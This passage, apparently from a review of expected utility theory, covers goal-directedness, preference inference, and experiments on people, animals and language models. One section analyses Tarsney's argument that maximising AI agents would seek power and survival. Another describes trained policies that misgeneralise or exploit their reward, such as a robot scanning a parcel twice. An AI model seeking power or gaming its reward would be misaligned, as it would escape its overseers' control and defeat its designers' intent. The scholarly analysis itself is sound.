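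In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a policy act at random some of the time. The score from the search fell from 26.1 with 10% random actions to 2.9 with 50% and about 0.1 with 90%. So not every policy counts as pursuing a goal when utility depends only on the agent's location. If utility may depend on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how far a language model pursues goals about its own text.

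Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that it isn't clear what wanting cheese means. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or only claim it for later. Each interpretation gives a different list of outcomes and possibly a different score, so they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also point out that a mouse competing with another mouse might move away from the cheese as a bluff, which would mislead anyone using a measure designed for one agent.

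The score depends on the list of outcomes, but once we fix the list, it is as objective as any other measure of predictive accuracy. Experiments can also help us choose between lists. For example, if we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse runs after the new one, "any piece of cheese" describes its goal better than "that particular piece".

### Goals and mistakes

A good prediction may still leave it unclear what the agent wants, because we can often explain the same behaviour by different goals and different mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, biases included. At least three strange pairs fit any policy perfectly:

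- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the agent in fact does
- a planner that carries out the policy whatever the reward is, and a reward of 0 for everything.

Preferring short descriptions doesn't exclude these pairs, because they are about as short as a description can be. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy, and each strange pair is the policy plus a few instructions. We can also reverse both the planner and the reward in a sensible description by adding a few bits, which turns a fairly good chess player who wants to win into one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing.

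Armstrong and Mindermann add that a sensible description of a person is probably longer than the strange ones. It would have to specify every bias, including how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is informal, since nobody has a precise definition of a sensible description.

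A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, 0.69, as one that always reaches it, because the measure allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. This is reasonable, but it assumes that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which their behaviour alone doesn't establish.

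Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions of this sort, which they call normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

Their argument is also less damaging if we only want to predict behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, which leaves nothing to predict. Real observers see only some of the agent's choices, and a preference for simple descriptions can still help them guess the rest. The distinction between goals and mistakes matters much more to someone who wants to help the agent, since a chess player who loses while trying to win needs different help from one who wants to lose.

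### What past behaviour implies about new environments

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do in a new environment. They give the observer a lot of help by assuming that it can see how much utility each outcome has for the agent, and that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

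Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system prefers treatment 1. Now suppose the system is used in a hospital where every patient takes a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40% of patients had that level. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half.

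This seems to favour treatment 1 even more, but nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with their blood pressure at the new level. The training data are compatible with treatment 1 working for 40% to 100% of patients at the new hospital, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. A system could therefore believe that treatment 1 will work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, or that treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

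We could predict the choice if more of the training patients had already been at the new level. Let s be their share, and suppose that treatment 1 still works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Treatment 1 then works for at least s of the new patients, and treatment 0 for at most 0.5s + (1 − s). The first number is larger when s is above two thirds, so the system must then choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind that rules out an action, and show that whenever an action doesn't meet it, some beliefs that fit the observations would make that action the best one.

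If the system learns that something about blood pressure will be different but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. Weaker assumptions also make prediction harder. In the original example, the system might believe that treatment 1 is up to 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 at the new hospital. If we allow its beliefs to differ slightly from the training data, this rises to 55 points in one case Bellot and colleagues calculate. Watching the system in several environments helps, because it rules out more of the beliefs it might have.

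These results limit what we can learn by testing estimated utilities on new choices. If the environment has changed and the prediction fails, the agent may still be maximising expected utility, but with beliefs we did not expect. To treat a failed prediction as evidence against the model, we would have to restrict the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities, or test the agent on new choices in an environment it already knows.

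### When maximisers seek power

Some writers on AI risk try to predict an agent's behaviour without observing it. They argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so most capable agents will seek it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines what must be true for this argument to succeed. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that the threat of exploitation would make them do so.

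Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves a utility function just as likely as before, that no range of utility functions is impossible, and that the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes.

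Suppose an agent wants one item and can go either to a shop that sells apples, bananas and carrots or to one that sells only apples and bananas. It is never indifferent between two items. There is a one-third chance that it likes carrots best, in which case it goes to the first shop. Otherwise both shops are equally good and it picks one at random. Its overall probability of going to the first shop is therefore 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. Tarsney proves general results for four ways of comparing power.

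| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| The same lotteries as the other position, and more | More than half the time |
| The same lotteries, with room to adjust each of them in every direction | Almost always |
| The same lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, and more | At least half the time |
| The same lotteries after relabelling, with room to adjust each of them in every direction | More than half the time |

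Survival is roughly an example of the first kind. A surviving agent could usually get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it has other options too. In positions of the second kind, the agent would even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain the extra power.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents are likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent exclude any one of them and gives the other three equal chances. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome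 and 0 to the rest prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

The prediction is stronger if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would want such power unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up too much to get it. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from the argument in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky.

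The results depend heavily on the assumption that goals are random, which Tarsney doesn't defend as a description of real AI systems. Training might reliably produce systems with little interest in power. The results also depend on the choice of outcomes. If every history counts as a separate outcome, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome, so one position can never offer all the lotteries of another and more. It also can't leave room to adjust them in every direction, because the agent can no longer reach the histories that begin with the other action. Only the comparison in the third row can still apply, and it guarantees only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.

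## How well does the model describe people and animals?

When the outcomes are sums of money, people rarely fit the expected utility model exactly, and how closely they fit depends heavily on the options they are given. Some experiments test only whether any utility function fits a person's choices. Others test whether the person ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is a much stricter test.

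### Dividing a budget

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 choices each. In each round, the participant divided points between a blue account and a red one, and a random draw with equal chances decided which account paid out. The prices of blue and red points changed between rounds.

Suppose a person's budget in one round buys 100 blue points, 50 red points or a mixture. They pick 20 blue and 40 red, although 40 blue and 20 red would have cost only 80% of the budget. In another round the prices are swapped, and they pick 40 blue and 20 red, although 20 blue and 40 red would now have cost only 80% of the budget. If they like having more points, no utility function fits both choices.

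The efficiency score measures how serious such conflicts are. In this example it is 0.8, because the conflict disappears if we treat each choice as evidence only against options that cost less than 80% of the budget. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average, while simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659. Choi and colleagues report that 22.8% of the real participants had no conflicts and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for counting someone as a maximiser. So most people chose far more consistently than the random simulations, but more than half fell short of a fairly lenient standard.

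The score also predicted household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. This suggests that the conflicts are not just clicking errors, though a correlation can't show that inconsistency makes people poorer.

A person can score high without maximising expected utility. Someone who puts every point in the blue account scores 1, even though red points are often cheaper and just as likely to pay. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped and scored the combined set. The swap should make no difference to someone who cares only about money, but the average score fell to 0.733.

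In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2021) used three accounts instead of two and calculated how well each participant's choices fitted three increasingly strict models. The middle model requires participants never to prefer one gamble to another if it gives no better chance of reaching any sum and a lower chance of reaching at least one.

| Model | Share of participants scoring above 0.9 |
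|---|---|
| Some utility function that increases with money | 76.8% |
| The same, and never prefers a plainly worse gamble | 48.2% |
| Expected utility | 36.9% |

Most of the drop comes from violations of requirements more basic than expected utility. Most participants did violate independence, but these violations were small compared with their inconsistent rankings and choices of plainly worse gambles. This is awkward for expected utility theory and also for its best-known rivals, which mostly relax independence and keep the other requirements.

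People's consistency in an experiment may also be a poor predictor of their consistency elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, recruited 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain for a similar budget experiment, and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average efficiency score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but each person's two scores were uncorrelated. Among another 302 customers, scores for dividing money between risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with scores for dividing money between oneself and a stranger, and at 0.31 with scores for buying ham and tomatoes in an experiment.

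The supermarket scores are weaker evidence for the model than they look. Chen and colleagues randomly shuffled each person's spending shares across the prices and tested whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the 5% significance level, 77% of people passed this test in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. A shopper who spends about the same share on meat every month will rarely make inconsistent choices, even if she ignores prices.

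### How often people show the Allais pattern

If outcomes are sums of money, the Allais pattern is inconsistent with expected utility, so its frequency is a more direct test. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) summarise their earlier reanalysis of 81 experimental designs with 8,947 observations. The pattern was significantly more common than its reverse in 46.9% of the designs and significantly less common in 19.8%. The other third showed no systematic difference.

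The reverse pattern, in which people gamble when they could have a sure thing but choose the safer option when both are long shots, violates independence just as much. The share of people who violate the axiom in either direction varies widely across the experiments collected in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko. In one, the economist John Conlisk offered imaginary prizes of millions of dollars, either as simple gambles or as the same gambles broken into three steps. In another, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller compared imaginary millions with real prizes of up to about $28.

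| Experiment | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, simple gambles | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, gambles in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, small real prizes | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students, small real prizes | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

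Expected utility fits the answers of about half the people in the first row and 92% of those in the last row. The pattern is more likely to appear when the prizes are huge and imaginary, the middle prize is nearly as large as the top one, and the gambles are described as plain lists of probabilities.

Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) raised the stakes in the Allais problem and found that deviations from expected utility increased (*How Real is Hypothetical?*). When people obey the axiom in experiments with real money, the small prizes may therefore explain more of the result than the real payment does.

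### Errors that look like preferences

Allais also described a simpler conflict, called the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Dividing two expected utilities by four can't change which is larger, so a maximiser must choose the $3,000 option both times or the $4,000 option both times. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect in 59.4% of 143 experimental designs and the reverse in 10.5%.

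Random errors could produce this result even if everyone's underlying preferences obeyed the axioms. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the $3,000 option, but misjudges the value of each gamble by a random amount. In the second problem, the true difference in value between the options is a quarter as large, but the errors are the same size. If the errors are normally distributed and 80% of people take the $3,000 option in the first problem, about 58% will in the second. About 33% of people would then show the common-ratio effect and 12% the reverse.

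In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of the kind the common-ratio effect seems to reveal.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can mislead too, because errors can push a perfect maximiser's average valuations in almost any direction. They prefer a stricter test using choices. Errors of the kind just described can shrink a majority towards 50% but not below it, so the effect counts only if most people choose the safer option in the first problem and most choose the riskier one in the second. In the best-known version, published by the psychologists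 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, these majorities were 80% and 65%. Of the 143 designs, 41% pass this test and 7% show the reverse pattern.

A more elaborate account of errors can still explain why the majority's choice switches between two problems. If two thirds of people prefer the safer option, and they make no errors in the first problem but choose at random in the second, the safer option's share falls from two thirds to one third. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test which allows for such errors can hardly detect any violations. They simulated people who clearly violated expected utility, and the permissive test rejected the model in 3 of 10,000 samples, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. Their objection is persuasive, because errors that affect only one group in only one problem need their own explanation.

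Under the stricter test, the effect appeared in only 10% of the designs McGranaghan and colleagues used, and the reverse effect appeared in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think this is because those designs cover a much wider range of prizes and probabilities. Even simulated people with a built-in tendency to the common-ratio effect showed it in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Independence therefore fails reliably in a fairly narrow set of problems, where the two options are close in value, and experimenters have mostly studied problems of that kind.

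### Prospect theory and other rivals

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain choices like these. It changes expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more than equal gains. When weighting outcomes, they also overstate small probabilities and understate large ones.

A numerical example shows how the distortion produces the common-ratio effect. In one of Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulations, people treat an 80% chance as if it were about 68%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. If $3,000 is worth 1 to them, $4,000 is worth 1.26. They therefore prefer a certain $3,000, which scores 1, to an 80% chance of $4,000, which scores 0.68 × 1.26 = 0.86. But they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000, which scores about 0.33, to a 25% chance of $3,000, which scores 0.29.

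Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the questions that inspired Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, although the effects were often weaker than in 1979. This is strong evidence that the violations of expected utility are not peculiar to one group of students. It doesn't show how common they are in everyday decisions, because Kahneman and Tversky picked the questions to expose them.

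In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to find the version of each theory that best predicted the choices. For expected utility theory, for example, this meant finding the best utility function. Prospect theory predicted the choices better than expected utility theory, and models in which the value of a gamble depends on the alternative predicted them better still.

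Other experiments support this last result. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) varied the correlation between the two gambles' prizes and found that distorted probabilities and the influence of the alternative both help to explain Allais choices. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wide range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that conflict with both expected utility and its leading rivals. Prospect theory describes choices between gambles better than expected utility over money does, but it isn't correct either.

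### Rabin's argument about small bets

Refusals of small bets create a different problem, which doesn't involve comparing two choices. Someone might refuse an even chance of losing £100 or gaining £110, however wealthy they were. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if diminishing marginal utility of wealth were the reason, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing £1,000 or gaining any sum. That would be absurdly cautious, so diminishing marginal utility can't plausibly explain why they refuse the small bet.

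To see why, divide the person's wealth into blocks of £110. If they refuse the bet, the next £110 is worth no more to them than the last £100 they already have. If each extra pound is worth less than the one before, the last £100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last £110. So each block of £110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it.

Let the last block they own be worth 1 unit of utility. All the blocks they could ever gain are then worth at most

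10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + ... = 10

units in total. Going down, the blocks are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and the nine blocks that make up £990 are worth at least 13.6 units. Losing £1,000 therefore costs more than any prize can make up for.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the person would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth. If they would refuse it only while their wealth was within £10,000 of its present level, the same calculation implies that they would refuse to risk £1,000 for an even chance of £2 million, a bet hardly anyone would refuse.

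But the four axioms don't require utility to depend on total wealth. Suppose a person's outcomes are changes in wealth, with each pound gained worth 1 and each pound lost worth −2. The small bet then has an expected utility of ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45, so they refuse it whatever their wealth. An even chance of losing £1,000 or gaining £2,500 has an expected utility of 250, so they accept it. This person maximises expected utility over gains and losses, so Rabin's argument doesn't apply to them. Choi and colleagues likewise treat the argument as an objection to expected utility over wealth.

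Defining utility over gains and losses instead of total wealth avoids Rabin's argument, but it makes behaviour harder to predict. Two people who end up with £10,000 can assign it different utilities because one has just lost £1,000 and the other has just won £1,000. To predict their choices, we need to know what each person compares the result with, and this reference point can change even when what they own stays the same. Economists who model savings or insurance usually prefer utility over wealth because it avoids this complication, so Rabin's argument counts against a version of the model that many people use.

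### Starlings, ants and monkeys

Experimenters can't explain a gamble to an animal, so they train it on each option and then watch its repeated choices. *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2013) describes starlings trained on options that differed either in how long food took to arrive or how likely it was to arrive. The birds' preferences were transitive, and adding a third option didn't change their preference between the other two.

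That last result matters because adding a poor option can't change how a fixed utility function for food ranks two better ones. Other organisms do show such a change when the options differ in more than one respect. *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (Latty and Beekman, 2011) describes an experiment on slime moulds, which are single cells without brains. They were offered foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were. Slime moulds avoid light, so they had to trade food quality against darkness. Their preferences were transitive, but they chose one of the foods more often when an inferior third option was available.

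An extra option sometimes affects an animal's choice by changing how hungry the animal is. A bird that gets some of its meals from a poor source may be hungrier when it chooses between two good ones, and hunger can reasonably affect the choice. In *State-dependent decisions cause apparent violations of rationality in animal choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) found that an inferior option shifted starlings' choices when it also affected their energy reserves, and that the shift disappeared when the experimenters removed this difference. In this case, adding hunger to the description of the outcome is not just an ad hoc way to make the model fit, because the experimenters could manipulate hunger separately.

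Groups can be more consistent than their members. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found that when ants were choosing a new nest, adding an inferior third option changed the preferences of single ants but not those of whole colonies. This may be because most ants in a colony visit only one or two of the sites, so few compare all three. The reverse can happen on a company board, where majority votes can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent.

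Few animal experiments test the axioms about lotteries directly. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (*Nonhuman primates satisfy utility maximization in compliance with the continuity axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, 2021) found that four rhesus monkeys satisfied continuity, as far as repeated choices could show. But Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (*Risky choice*, 2022) found that monkeys violated independence, and that distorted weighting of probabilities could explain this, as it can in people.

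Keith Stanovich argued in *Why humans are (sometimes) less rational than other animals* (2013) that many animals fit the axioms of expected utility theory better than people do. He thinks simpler minds satisfy the axioms more easily because they respond to fewer features of a situation. A person offered a gamble may also think about regret, fairness or how the choice reflects on them, and each of these can change from one problem to the next.

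This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that animals are more rational than people. The starlings chose between options that differed in one respect, after long training, with a small reward each time. People also do well in similar conditions. When the prizes were small and real, 92% of Huck and Müller's students were consistent with expected utility. When animals have to trade one feature against another or choose between gambles, they make some of the same "mistakes" as people. Animals may seem more rational mostly because of which tests they can take.

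### Noisy preferences or imprecise ones

People who violate the axioms may have stable preferences but make mistakes when they choose. Expected utility theory could then describe what someone wants accurately without describing each of their choices accurately. This account fits the finding that people often choose differently when they face the same problem twice within a few minutes. It also explains why violations become rarer when experimenters describe the gambles more simply, since simpler descriptions should reduce mistakes.

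Errors don't explain everything, however, because independent errors can't easily reverse the majority's choice, as they would have to in 41% of the common-ratio designs. Also, as Choi and colleagues point out, a person who copes with a complicated problem by following a simple rule can score perfectly for consistency, although the utility function that fits the rule needn't represent what they want.

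Another explanation, from Thoma's *The precision fallacy* (2026), is that people's attitudes are often too vague to determine a complete and consistent ranking. She gives the example of someone choosing between three flats at the same rent.

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

The person cares about all three features but has no settled view of how much commuting an extra room is worth, so they choose whichever option is better on more of them. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so their preferences form a cycle. They would make the same choices if asked again tomorrow, so the cycle is not a slip. Thoma notes that most evidence of intransitive preferences comes from choices between options that, like these, differ in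 several respects.

Someone without a settled trade-off may also choose according to whatever is on their mind. They might take a small flat near work after an annoying commute, but a large one near the woods if the estate agent has pictures of nature on the wall. Psychologists describe such preferences as constructed on the spot. The person would say the pictures don't affect which flat is better, so treating "chosen after seeing the pictures" as a separate outcome would misdescribe what they care about.

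Thoma applies the same idea to risk. A person with the Allais pattern could become consistent by playing safe in both problems or by gambling in both. If they had a definite attitude to risk and had made a mistake, one of these corrections would be right. Thoma hypothesises that often nothing about the person determines which is right, but she accepts that some violations have other causes.

She mainly criticises preference purification, in which economists estimate the consistent preferences a person would have if they made no mistakes, and use these to judge which policies would benefit that person. She argues that even if people ought to satisfy the axioms, it doesn't follow that there is one set of consistent preferences they ought to have. The flat-hunter could become consistent by deciding that size matters most or that commuting does, but either way they would be making a new decision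 rather than discovering a preference they already had.

The two readings make different predictions. If someone has stable preferences and makes random errors, their most frequent answers to repeated questions should form a consistent ranking. If their attitudes are imprecise, those answers may still form a cycle or change with the surroundings. The improvement test also helps distinguish the readings. Making flat C slightly larger should lead someone who was exactly indifferent between C and D to prefer C, but may not do so for someone with imprecise attitudes.

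Inconsistent choices probably reflect errors in some cases and imprecise attitudes in others. Errors can explain much of the inconsistency in choices between small gambles, where people have only money and probabilities to consider and their answers are often close to consistent. Imprecise attitudes better explain choices between options with many features, such as flats or jobs. A precise utility function may still predict these choices when one option is clearly better, but its exact numbers imply trade-offs that the person hasn't decided on.

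## How well does the model describe AI systems?

Experimenters have to infer what a person or a starling wants, but a programmer can write a utility function directly into an AI system. Chess engines work roughly this way. Most other AI systems learn their behaviour in training, and their developers don't know what preferences the systems will have, if any. Expected utility maximisation therefore describes some AI systems better than it describes any animal, but it describes others only for certain kinds of choice.

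### Chess engines

A chess engine comes closest to fitting the literal reading of the model, in which an agent calculates expected utilities and acts on them. Its programmers decide what each result is worth, normally 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Many modern engines use a neural network to estimate how likely each result is, and search through possible continuations for the move with the best expected score.

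| | Win | Draw | Loss | Score if a draw is worth 0.5 | Score if a draw is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.625 | 0.495 |
| Sharp move | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0.575 | 0.545 |

The engine normally plays the quiet move. If a player who badly needs a win lowered the value of a draw to 0.3, the engine would play the sharp move instead. We can correctly predict how the engine's behaviour will change when we change its utility function, and this is about the strongest evidence we could have that expected utility maximisation describes it.

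Even so, the engine only roughly maximises expected utility. It can't search every continuation, so a stronger engine often finds a better move. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, programmers have worked out perfect play and stored it in tables. An engine that looks up its moves in these tables behaves exactly as if it were maximising expected utility, but it doesn't calculate any expected utilities.

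*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, contrasting a thermostat, which maintains a set temperature, with a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead. Expected utility maximisation describes the engine so well partly because a chess game can end only in a win, a loss or a draw.

### Policies trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program called a policy, usually a neural network, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The finished policy need not contain the reward or pursue it.

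Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in buildings where the reception desk is always beside a red door, and rewards it for leaving parcels at the desk. Going to the desk and going to the red door earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. In a building with the desk and the door at opposite ends, a robot that learned to go to the red door would take every parcel to the wrong place. We could still describe that robot as maximising expected utility, but its utility function would assign high utility to reaching red doors. Another robot might learn to follow the left-hand wall because that always worked in training, and that simple rule would describe its behaviour better than any goal.

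*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a trained system can consistently fail to do what its designers wanted. Its behaviour can differ from the training objective, as with the red door, or the training objective can differ from the intended one. In the second case, a robot rewarded for each scan at the desk might scan the same parcel twice.

The literal reading may be true of some trained policies, since a network could learn to search internally for good actions. High reward doesn't establish this, because learned reactions can work just as well in familiar situations. The as-if reading is usually only roughly true, because training rarely finds the best possible policy. Even when it does, we know only that the policy is best for the reward in situations like those it was trained on.

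### Utilities fitted to language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Its developers don't write a utility function into it, so researchers have tried to infer one from its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers put the options in both orders and usually asked each version of a question ten times.

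The researchers then modelled each outcome's utility as an average plus a random error. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each error has a variance of ½, the AI should pick the first outcome 84% of the time. Larger AI models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in larger models. This tests the expected utility formula because the utilities were fitted to how reliably a model preferred one outcome to another, and the method did not force a lottery's utility to match the average for its prizes. But it is a less direct test than looking for the Allais pattern.

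The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the activity inside the networks. The models therefore contain some information about how they rank outcomes, but this doesn't show that they multiply utilities by probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly resemble expected utility maximisers as they grow. Their data show that trend, but even the largest models gave many answers that the utilities didn't predict.

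### The order of the options

Some of these models answered "A" whichever outcome had that label. Averaging the answers over both orders of the outcomes turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, which the fitted utility model treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend this approach by showing that the utilities then predict other choices better.

That is good evidence that the habit appears mostly where a model has no strong preference, but such a model need not be indifferent. If it kept answering "A" after a small improvement to option B, it would fail the improvement test, so its preferences would be incomplete.

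The size of the order effect varies greatly between models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no order bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of identical portfolios and found that most, including GPT-4o, strongly favoured one position. The two findings are compatible if position mainly breaks ties, which does not worsen the outcome when the portfolios are identical.

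Buchanan and Foster's results were harder to reconcile with expected utility maximisation when they added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one already on offer. If a language model picks A over B by three to two, and fixed utilities with the usual kind of random error explain its choices, those odds should stay the same after the addition. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is different from the independence axiom. On a scale where 1 means no change in the odds, the language models scored between 0.122 and 0.920.

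### One ranking or several

The newest test of transitivity, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), gave five models twelve sets of moral choices each, covering six levels of severity in two orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. No model's choices did so in all twelve sets, and whether they did depended on the severity and the order.

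In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, had preferences that formed a cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

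A condition called strong stochastic transitivity tests whether noise could explain such results. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the condition requires it to pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A model with a single ranking satisfies this if its errors have the same distribution for every item. The models tested violated the condition significantly on all four tasks, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

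This result is compatible with the description Mazeika and colleagues used, because they let some outcomes have larger errors than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with error variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 24.5. The model then picks A over B 84% of the time but A over C only 66% of the time, although it has a single ranking. However, unequal errors can't explain a cycle in the majority choices, such as the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

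Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Its answers can then form cycles, as the votes of a company board can. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, especially for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. In the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's answers needed only one ranking, those of the smaller and older Gemma 3 12B needed about two, and people's needed between two and three. But Gemma 4 31B's answers about jokes needed about three, so a model that is consistent on one subject may not be consistent on another.

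The separate rankings can reflect confusion about a fact as well as a conflict of values, and both produce the same statistical pattern. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in some of its rankings of American cities by population and 41st in its main one, when the correct position is 19th.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* found little support for mixtures of rankings. None of the five models satisfied the conditions for a mixture in most of its sets. One condition is that the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2, because any single ranking satisfies at most two of these choices. A model that makes them 90%, 90% and 40% of the time violates this condition, even though its majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. The two studies used different models and questions, so mixtures may describe some models and subjects but not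 others.

### Attitudes to risk

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) examined models' choices between gambles and sure payments. When the two had the same average value, most models took the gamble only 11–38% of the time. Prospect theory best described eight of the nine models, but losses counted 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as equal gains, compared with about twice as much in people. A utility function with diminishing returns can also produce a preference for sure payments, so this preference alone doesn't refute expected utility.

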